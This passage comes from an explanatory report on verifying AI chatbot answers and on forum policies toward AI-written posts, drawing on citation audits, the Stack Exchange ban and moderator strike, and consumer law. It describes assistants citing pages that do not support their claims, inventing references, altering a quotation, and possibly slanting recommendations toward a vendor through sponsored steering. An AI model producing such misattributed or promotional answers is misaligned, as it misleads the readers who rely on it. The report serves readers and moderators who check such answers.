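Checking the reply's eight claims at six minutes each takes 48 minutes, while a chatbot can write the reply in seconds. If each claim is 95% likely to be right, as assumed earlier, the reply has only a 66% chance of being free of errors, so the check is often worthwhile. But the expected number of errors per reply is 0.4 (8 × 0.05), so someone who checked every claim in many such replies would find about one error every two hours.

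It makes sense to start with the claims that would be expensive to get wrong. A check is worth making when

(1 − q) × L > C

where q is the chance that the claim is right, L is the expected loss from acting on it if it's wrong, and C is the cost of checking. Suppose that the office has a 2% chance of a ransomware attack in a year and would spend $20,000 redrawing its work if the lock were off. L is then $400, and a 5% chance of error makes the check worth $20. Six minutes of someone's time at $30 an hour costs $3. If a wrong figure for deleted files would cost the office only about $40, that check is worth $2 and the asker can skip it.

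For this office, the first things to check are the price, server coverage and default settings. This takes 18 minutes and uncovers the problems most likely to change the decision.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that supports setting priorities when checking an answer. Eighteen people checked long AI answers in limited time with each of two tools, one that ranked the doubtful passages and one that only showed how confident the model was. They checked more efficiently with the ranking and found the work less demanding. In an earlier study by the same team, 12 readers were suspicious of very specific details, vague passages and contradictions. Those are sensible places to look for errors, but a suspicious detail may not matter. For example, the "under three hours" claim is specific, but a small office could probably accept a restore that takes five.

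A chatbot can do some of the reading if the asker gives it the document and asks for the exact sentence that supports each claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, answered eight questions about journal articles with 86–98% accuracy. The asker should still search the document for the quoted sentence, which takes a few seconds.

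### How often citations support the claims beside them

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent audit of ordinary chats. The researchers collected 171,264 ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek conversations donated by 613 people, and ran 1,000 prompts on newer models. For answers that used web search, software split the text into single claims and a model compared each claim with the web pages. Human checkers agreed with the model's judgements 93% of the time.

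The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases, depending on the assistant and the setting. Other citations in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims matched a page the assistant had retrieved but never cited. At least 15–20% of claims matched no page the assistant had retrieved.

A citation that doesn't support a claim is weak evidence that the claim is false. In ChatGPT's answers, claims that matched an uncited page scored 3.33 out of 5 for factual accuracy, close to the 3.47 for claims supported by the adjacent citation. Claims that matched no page scored 2.84, so a reader who can't find support anywhere has more reason to doubt the claim.

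Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, can also cite pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the cited page supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims. An asker who only checks that a link opens to a relevant headline would miss most of these failures.

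More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that models mix up facts when combining too many pages.

The true rates may be somewhat better than these figures. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences that the citation may not have been intended to cover. The model that judged the claims also counted uncertain cases as failures.

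Whole answers fail source checks more often than single statements do. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites an earlier audit in which 50–90% of answers from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. At that rate, an answer with five independent statements has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of being fully supported.

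Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 AI answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. The broadcasters put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Sourcing problems included unsupported claims, incorrect attributions and no sources at all.

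Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing problem, with significant sourcing errors in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 18%. The assistants had also been asked to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which may have led them to credit a broadcaster for something they found elsewhere. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

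How often a chatbot cites sources is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% of its answers but was right 93.7% of the time. The study compared only six models, so it could have missed a modest link between citing and accuracy.

### References that don't exist or don't fit

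When a link fails, the page may have disappeared or may never have existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to separate these cases in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Of the addresses that ten AI systems cited, 5–18% didn't open, and 3–13% also had no archived copy, which suggests the systems invented them.

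Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent had the highest rate of apparently invented addresses, at 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's research agent. Most of the OpenAI agent's failed links were to real pages that had since gone offline. Amani and colleagues, whose data include newer models, found that only 1–2% of cited addresses were invented.

An asker can make the same check by pasting the failed address into the archive. If a copy exists, it may still support the claim, and its date shows how old the information is. If there is no copy, the asker can search for the title in quotation marks. The archive doesn't save every page, so a missing copy alone doesn't prove the reference was invented.

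Invented references also get into published work. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an audit that estimated there were about 146,000 of them in preprints and journal articles from 2025. Someone checking an answer could therefore follow a real link to a real article and find that sources it cites don't exist.

Some references are real but irrelevant. *BizSage* (2026) reports that about 40% of the genuine citations from one research system, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields. Software that only checks whether a reference exists would pass these citations, so someone has to read the cited passage.

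### Several sources that are really one

Three pages that all give the same restore speed may have copied it from one press release. If each of three sources has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1% if they worked independently, but 10% if two of them copied the third.

An asker can count the real sources by following each citation back until it reaches an original record or stops. Identical phrasing, the same unusual mistake, or the same rounded number without a link suggests copying.

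An answer's citations don't always lead to a primary document. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini credited a claim to Wikipedia without linking to it. Wikipedia attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article. Gemini also credited Radio France for a quotation but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of it. The quotation came from a comedy segment, and Gemini had added words to it. A reader who saw three well-known names in the answer could have thought it was well sourced.

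AI-written pages make circular sourcing more likely. *Synthetic Sources?* examined the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited in reply to 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The detector Pangram classified about 16% of those pages as AI-written. Such a page can be accurate, but its text may come from a model that was trained on the same websites as the assistant citing it. An assistant could also cite a page that repeats an error from an earlier AI answer, which would make the error look confirmed when nobody had checked it.

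A respected publisher doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) describes a report from the consulting firm KPMG that contained AI hallucinations, which are material made up by a model. The primary document for a statistic in a consulting report is the survey or dataset behind it.

### When the vendor is the only source

AI assistants differ widely in how often they cite service providers' own websites. In a 90-day collection of answers about such providers, *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that 64% of ChatGPT's citations led to those sites. For Gemini, 83% led to other websites, with Reddit accounting for 13%.

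The best source depends on the claim. Vendor A's website is the best source for the price of its Team plan, and a Reddit comment from last year is a poor one. For restore speed, a user's report could be more useful than the vendor's page, unless the vendor planted it.

The asker can look for an outside security audit to check the claims that only Vendor A documents. The audit should name the product and version, and the asker should check what it covered. For example, an audit of the company's data centre wouldn't show whether files are encrypted before they leave a laptop.

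Trying the product may be quicker. During a free trial, someone in the office could back up a folder, delete a file and restore it, then try to delete a locked backup. The test takes longer than six minutes and can't reproduce a real attack, but unlike the manual, it would show whether the lock works on the office's own machines with the settings they use.

### When there is no document to open

When a figure keeps changing, an asker needs its date as well as its source. In the EBU study, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll rose as rescuers found more bodies, so an answer could match an official figure and still be out of date.

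A reader checking an answer about experience with a product will find partial records at best. Repair statistics or a manufacturer's recall notice may exist for a laptop's hinge, for example, but these cover only the faults that somebody reported.

If nobody else can check a claim, such as the poster's story about moving an office to Vendor A, the right verdict is "not enough evidence" rather than "false".

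### Whether sources make readers more careful

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that sources help readers a little. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

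| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the system whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but people shown sources still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. They were also more confident in their responses to those questions than people who saw no sources (5.43 versus 4.92 on a seven-point scale).

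Participants opened at least one link in only 22–28% of cases. When the AI's answer was wrong and came without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' accuracy from 21.8% to 31.8%. If about a third of the people who clicked corrected their answer as a result, that would explain the whole gain. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant and generally accurate pages, even beside the wrong answers, so anyone who read them had a good chance of finding the mistake. Links like those in the audits would presumably help less.

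People may click even less outside an experiment. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

Showing people more detailed evidence can lower their trust in an AI model without changing how much of its text they keep. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked 26 researchers at NASA to edit AI-written text about Mars missions. The researchers rated their trust in the model at 4.22 out of 7 when the text had ordinary citations, and at 3.68 when a display matched each claim to its evidence and marked unsupported claims. They kept about as much of the AI's text with the display as with ordinary citations (similarity scores of 0.75 and 0.73), and they found the display harder to use.

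The score counts changed words, so it would hardly reflect small but important corrections, such as fixing one wrong number, which some participants may have made. Still, the result suggests that doubt alone isn't enough. An asker is more likely to benefit from choosing two or three claims in advance and checking them against the documents.

### What documents can't show about motive

In the fictional check of Vendor A, the documents contradicted two claims and only partly supported three others. All five problems made the product look better than it is. If each were equally likely to help or harm Vendor A, the chance of all five helping would be about 3%, so the person who asked might conclude that someone had slanted the answer.

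But careless summarizing could produce the same pattern. Most of the errors were omitted conditions, such as yearly payment or the charge for servers. Conditions usually limit what a buyer gets, so leaving them out nearly always makes the product look better. A model that had learned from Vendor A's advertising would make similar errors without being instructed to promote Vendor A.

Different provenance records would be needed to tell the possible causes apart:

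| Possible cause | Record that would help show it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated training data | The model's name and date, and a log showing that it didn't search | The AI company, and partly the poster |
| Reliance on the vendor's advertising | The text of the pages retrieved, as it stood that day | The AI company |
| A request from the poster to promote Vendor A | The full conversation | The poster and the AI company |
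| Sponsored steering | The system prompt and the advertising contract | The assistant's operator |
| A planted post | Payment or employment records | The vendor or its agency |
| An unpaid vendor preference | Many repeated answers from the same model | Anyone who collects them |

*From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating the citations in an answer as a full list of the pages the assistant retrieved. In the donated chats that Amani and colleagues studied, assistants cited between 1.8% (Grok) and 34.1% (DeepSeek) of the web addresses their searches returned. A page from Vendor A could therefore have influenced the answer without being cited.

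Even a complete log may not show the source of a particular sentence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that current records may list what an agent did without showing which source supports which claim. For example, a log could show that the assistant opened Vendor A's price list, even though the $40 figure came from an old review. A more useful record would link each claim to the passage it came from.

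An asker may also want to know whether the answer hides a source's commercial interest. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose a test for this, which they write as

I × A × M × (1 − D)

Each letter is 1 for yes and 0 for no. I is whether the source has a relevant relationship with the vendor, A is whether the answer adopts the source's claim, M is whether the relationship affects how a reader should interpret the claim, and D is whether the answer adequately discloses the relationship. A result of 1 means the answer has left out something important.

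Suppose the claim about restore speed came from a reviewer who earns a commission on each sale of Vendor A. The reply attributes the claim to "independent tests" and doesn't mention the commission, so the result is 1, though the claim could still be accurate.

If any of the four values is unknown, the case stays unresolved. Zhou and colleagues accept ownership records, sponsorship disclosures and affiliate records as evidence of a relationship, but not a promotional tone or a high position in the search results. They have tested their software only on artificial records, so nobody yet knows how reliably people could apply the test to real answers. A result of 1 doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive the reader, because the model may have found the review without detecting the commission.

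If the poster shares their whole chatbot conversation, readers can see whether the poster asked it to recommend Vendor A or only pasted in the question. The conversation wouldn't show the operator's system prompt or whether a vendor had paid the poster.

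## Deciding what a site should do about AI-written answers

A site has to set its rules without knowing who wrote most of its answers or why. Some rules deal with how an answer was written and others with the poster's interests, so a site may need more than one. The best evidence comes from Stack Exchange, a network whose sites adopted different rules within a few months of each other.

### The best case for each rule

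One argument for a ban is that anyone who wants a chatbot's answer can get one in seconds, so people who ask on a site probably want something else. Stack Exchange's *Proposed changes to Help Center articles* (2024) gives this reason and adds that models can't cite their sources to the network's standard. A ban also spares volunteers from checking long answers that took no effort to write. But the site loses some good answers, and moderators have to judge whether a person or a model wrote a text.

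A site that allows AI text with attribution keeps the good AI answers and lets readers know that AI wrote them. *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)* contains a draft rule for the Python forum under which posters would disclose any tool that had written all or part of a post. Honest posters can easily follow such a rule, but moderators still have to detect undisclosed AI text, as they would under a ban.

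A site can also hide an AI-written answer until a person has verified it. This protects readers best, if the person really checks. The platform that Nie and colleagues built for unsolved questions publishes each AI answer with its prompt and invites experts to review it. Expert time limits this approach, since reviewers there had checked only 91 answers.

If a site requires posters to disclose any affiliation, readers can discount a vendor's praise and still use its technical advice. The rule applies equally to human and AI text. It depends on posters being honest, but it gives moderators clear grounds to act if they discover an undisclosed affiliation.

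Finally, moderators can remove promotion whether a person or a model wrote it. If an account recommends Vendor A in ten unrelated threads, moderators don't need to prove that a model wrote the posts or that anyone paid for them. They do risk deleting a recommendation that was right for the asker.

The rules would treat the invented Vendor A reply quite differently:

| Rule | What moderators must find out | Likely result for the Vendor A reply |
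|---|---|---|
| Ban | Whether a model wrote it | They delete it if they recognize it |
| Allow with attribution | Whether a model wrote it and the poster said so | They delete it or ask the poster to name the tool |
| Hide until verified | Whether its claims are true | It stays hidden until someone corrects the errors |
| Disclose affiliation | Whether the poster has a tie to Vendor A | It stays unless a tie comes to light |
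| Remove promotion | Whether the account keeps promoting the product | It probably stays, because the account has posted so little |

Only verification deals directly with the errors that would hurt the design office, such as those about the extra charge for servers and the ransomware lock that is off by default.

### Stack Overflow's ban and the instruction that weakened it

On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow announced its ban on AI-written answers. Its moderators faced large numbers of plausible but often wrong answers. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Didn't Start the Fire* that many came from newcomers trying to earn reputation quickly.

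On 29 May 2023, Stack Exchange privately told moderators across its network to stop treating detector results as evidence and to stop suspending people for AI-generated content in general. It later published the full text (Stack Exchange, 2023). The company had found that detectors wrongly flagged 32% of posts written before ChatGPT, and about 12% even when it required several detectors to agree.

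It also suspected bias against people who aren't native English speakers. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of participation would predict, while users in the United States received 0.6 times as many. These figures can't show how much of the difference was bias because, as one commenter pointed out, people in some countries may have used ChatGPT more.

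Under the instruction, moderators could act against AI use only if the poster had freely admitted it. Obvious chatbot text left in an answer, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission. Moderators could still suspend people who kept posting poor answers and use the existing astroturfing policy against anyone who flooded a site to promote a product.

A site could reasonably judge answers by their quality, because a wrong answer does the same harm whoever wrote it. But someone with the right expertise would then have to read each answer closely, which is the work the ban was meant to avoid.

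A shorter public version followed a day later and differed from the private one. A notice for members of Server Fault, a Stack Exchange site for system administrators, described the practical effect as the same. According to *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, sites now had to allow AI-generated posts that met their other rules.

### The strike and the settlement

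Moderators began planning a strike in a private online channel on 1 June 2023 and published an open letter four days later. Strikers stopped moderating, and many ordinary members stopped asking, answering and voting. A volunteer-run spam detection system also went offline. One moderator told Wu and colleagues that Stack Overflow's moderators had the most leverage because their queues would fill up immediately.

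AI was only part of the dispute. Wu and colleagues studied 2,070 public messages and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Many participants traced the breakdown to 2019, when the company dismissed a well-known moderator without warning. A former moderator thought the same AI problem wouldn't have caused a strike in 2015. The company caused further anger when it decided to stop publishing its data dump, a downloadable copy of the sites' posts.

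The researchers contacted 195 people, so the 14 who agreed to talk may have had unusually strong feelings. The interviews also took place more than a year after the strike. But the public messages from the time support the interviewees' account and suggest that a company should consult its moderators before changing the rules they enforce.

Negotiations ended in agreement on 2 August. Stack Exchange then withdrew the May instruction, and the executive responsible apologized to moderators who had felt accused of racism. An interim policy let moderators act on one strong sign of AI authorship or several weak ones. They didn't have to report these signs each time, but they had to be able to explain a decision if company staff asked. The company also agreed to warn people who paste text into the answer box on sites that ban AI-written answers.

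The company kept the list of signs secret at the moderators' request. Publishing the list would help people avoid detection, but secrecy makes it harder for an honest poster to contest a mistake. Staff review offers some protection. One moderator said that, apart from the length of suspensions, things were pretty much back to how they had been.

*Reshaping platform governmentality*, another study of the strike, describes how moderators used the site's own features for their own purposes and negotiated for greater autonomy. Some contributors left anyway, often for Codidact, a similar but much smaller site run by a non-profit organization. A former Stack Exchange moderator told Wu and colleagues that communities fragment rather than migrate.

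### Rules that differ from site to site

In February 2024, the Stack Exchange network set a minimum standard that posters must reference any AI text they use. Individual sites can forbid AI text instead. Stack Exchange listed 25 that did, including Mathematics, Academia, Politics, Home Improvement and Pets. Stack Overflow already had its own ban.

The list includes only sites that had told the company about their policy, so it may be incomplete. English Language & Usage, for example, had announced a ban earlier but isn't on it. Askers and posters should therefore check the site's own help page. Stack Overflow has shown a banner about its policy since January 2024, and other sites can request one, according to Stack Exchange.

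On sites that allow AI text, posters must name the tool and make clear which parts it wrote. They don't have to include the prompt, though it would help readers judge their motive. Moderators can delete unreferenced AI text and remove any reputation the poster earned from it. Posting a lot of AI text in a short time can also break the rules, even if it is properly referenced.

The proposed help pages define AI-generated content as anything a tool wrote "in part or in whole" in response to a prompt. A site's ban could therefore cover an engineer's own answer if a chatbot had translated it into English. A strict reading would most hurt the non-native speakers the company had said it wanted to protect.

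### What the early bans changed

The best evidence on the effects of bans comes from Ma and colleagues, who studied the 18 Stack Exchange sites that had banned AI-written answers by April 2023. They matched sites on eight characteristics, including age, subject and number of questions, which left 15 sites with bans and 85 without. Using data from 30 November 2022 to 8 April 2023, they then estimated

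(change on sites with bans) − (change on sites without bans)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as ChatGPT's growing popularity.

| Sites | Change in number of questions | Change in share with an accepted answer within eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | +13% | −3.3 percentage points |
| Science and technology | No significant change | No significant change |
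| Other subjects | About +25% | −6.7 percentage points |

The number of answers per question didn't change significantly. The average site had only about 15 questions a week, so a 13% rise meant about two more a week. The share of questions with a timely accepted answer fell from roughly 16.7% to 13.4%, or by about a fifth.

Much of that fall may come from the extra questions. For every 100 questions asked before a ban, about 17 would have had an accepted answer within eight hours. After the ban, there would be 113 questions, and about 15 would have one. The community was solving nearly as many questions quickly, but each asker was less likely to get a quick solution.

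Ma and colleagues suggest that bans attracted people who wanted answers from other people, but also removed a fast way to write answers. To test this, two people rated ChatGPT's answers to 1,612 questions from across the network. After a ban, the number of questions rose on sites where ChatGPT had been less reliable, and quick solutions became rarer where it had been more reliable. Outside science and technology, questions and answers also became longer and more subjective.

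Wrongful deletions could be another reason for the slower solutions. Moderators on these sites used detectors alongside their own judgement, and the company later found the detectors very inaccurate. If moderators removed some human-written answers, askers would have had fewer to accept, but the study didn't test this.

### How far to trust those results

The comparison is better than looking only at sites before and after a ban, but the sites chose whether to have one. A site with unusually active members might have been more likely both to adopt a ban and to gain questions. Matching reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Some sites also banned AI text within days of ChatGPT's release, which left little time to observe them beforehand.

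The estimates are imprecise because the group with bans has only 15 sites. The 13% rise could be anything from about 4% to 25%. Another statistical method, designed for rules that start on different dates, found no significant effect across all sites, although the effects outside science and technology remained. Bans may still affect technical sites, where the change could be anything from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 24%.

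The results also don't apply directly to Stack Overflow. The busiest matched site never received more than about 525 questions in a week, whereas DevClass put Stack Overflow at 1,200 a day even after its decline. *Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with a subreddit and found that users posted fewer questions and answers after the ban. The number of first-time contributors also seemed to fall. Answers received more upvotes, which may mean they were better.

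Neither study measured whether bans made answers more accurate, and both concern the models of 2022 and 2023. Current models give better answers, so a ban now removes more answers that are correct. But better chatbots also make it less useful to paste their answers into a site, since askers can get those answers themselves.

### Answers that the site writes itself

A site that generates its own answers doesn't need to detect them. It knows the model, the prompt and the pages retrieved, so it can reasonably be held to a stricter standard than its members.

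Stack Exchange's Answer Assistant came close to such a standard. According to DevClass, the company tried it on Arts and Crafts, Raspberry Pi and User Experience after those sites' moderators agreed to take part. Sites could limit it to certain questions, such as old ones without answers, and members could edit a draft before approving it. The company wanted to reduce the number of unanswered questions and involve more members. The first reactions were mostly negative.

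Arts and Crafts is also on the list of sites that forbid AI text. The two policies are compatible if members object mainly to unchecked answers. But the check wasn't very demanding, since five upvotes on earlier answers gave a member enough reputation to approve an AI-written one. Someone could earn those for advice on knitting and then approve an answer about the safety of a glaze. Requiring reviewers to state what they had tested would give askers more to rely on.

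Reddit Answers and Stack Overflow's AI Assist have no comparable approval step. Reddit's advice about heroin and Quora's errors about typefaces reached readers before a volunteer could stop them.

Approving every reply would be impractical for a search tool with tens of millions of users, but a site could turn off AI answers for subjects such as drug doses, or let moderators turn them off in their own communities.

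### Reddit's measures against planted marketing

Reddit has concentrated on coordinated promotion, such as the campaign that r/Biohackers moderators described. It uses language models to look for patterns that its older filters missed, and it checks new accounts for warning signs to block bots and marketers before they post. TechCentral.ie's *Reddit deploys AI in fight against manipulation by bots* (2026) reports that, by Reddit's count, users saw 20% less spam in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

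That is more useful than the daily count of 25,000 flagged posts, which doesn't show how many planted posts get through or how many honest ones the system flags. But Reddit can count only the spam it eventually recognizes. A planted comment that passes for a customer's opinion would be missing from both years' totals, so the fall may reflect success against crude spam more than against careful marketing.

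Shanzila Ahmed of the marketing agency ReachLLM said that ChatGPT quickly quotes some of the agency's Reddit posts, while Reddit immediately removes others. Some clients have set up their own small subreddits to get around moderation. Reddit may ban their accounts for this, but until then a vendor can control both the recommendations and the moderators who are supposed to check them. An asker who finds a recommendation in a small subreddit should check who runs the subreddit and whether anyone there criticizes the product.

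Volunteer moderators made more than half of all removals on Reddit between July and December 2025, according to TechCentral.ie. The r/Biohackers moderators restricted whole subjects to weekly threads, so they evidently didn't think Reddit's systems were enough. Reddit could help by showing moderators which accounts its systems flag as possibly working together, since moderators usually can't compare accounts across the whole site as Reddit can.

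### What the law requires

Consumer law in the US, the UK and the EU forbids many planted posts, whether a person or a model wrote them. The US Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides call for clear disclosure of any connection with a seller that readers wouldn't expect, such as a job or a payment. The commission's rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, bans businesses from writing or selling any that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. A planted Reddit comment could count as a testimonial, because the term covers promotional messages that readers are likely to take for a customer's experience.

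In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews and reviews that hide an incentive since April 2025. Businesses that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to keep them out, and the regulator can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders to pose as consumers, and since May 2022 it has specifically forbidden them to submit or commission false reviews and endorsements.

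If a marketer for Vendor A had invented the sentence about moving "our own office", the post would probably be illegal in all three places. If someone with no connection to the company had pasted the same sentence from a chatbot, these laws probably wouldn't apply, because they are aimed at businesses and people acting for them. Both posts would mislead the asker equally, so sites also need their own rules.

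Enforcement against AI-written reviews has had a setback in the US. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Rytr, a writing tool, of letting subscribers produce detailed reviews from very little information, and obtained an order against that feature. The commission set the order aside in December 2025.

The law is less settled on who is responsible when a company's own AI gives a wrong answer. In September 2025 the regional court in Frankfurt refused a doctors' association an injunction against Google over an AI Overview about an operation. The court didn't find the text wrong when read as a whole, but it accepted that a false overview could in principle break competition law. That might help a business that loses patients or customers because of a false answer, but it does much less for a reader who acted on one.

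### Choosing rules for a particular site

Almost any site can require posters to disclose affiliations and can remove repeated promotion. Neither rule requires detecting AI-written text, and both would still make sense if AI-written answers became as accurate as the best human ones.

Whether a site should ban AI-written answers or require attribution depends on the site. A ban makes most sense where members come for personal experience, or where AI-written answers arrive faster than knowledgeable people can check them. Attribution seems better for a technical site with many unanswered questions, if askers can test the answers. A site that chooses a ban should also decide whether it covers using AI to translate or edit, and give people a way to appeal.

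Ma and colleagues propose a compromise: a site would mark some questions as open to AI-written answers and reserve others for people. The site could sensibly let the asker choose the label. Someone who needs a command they can test in a minute may welcome any answer that works, while someone who wants first-hand experience can reserve the question for people. Moderators would still have to deal with people who ignored the label, but they would know what the asker wanted.
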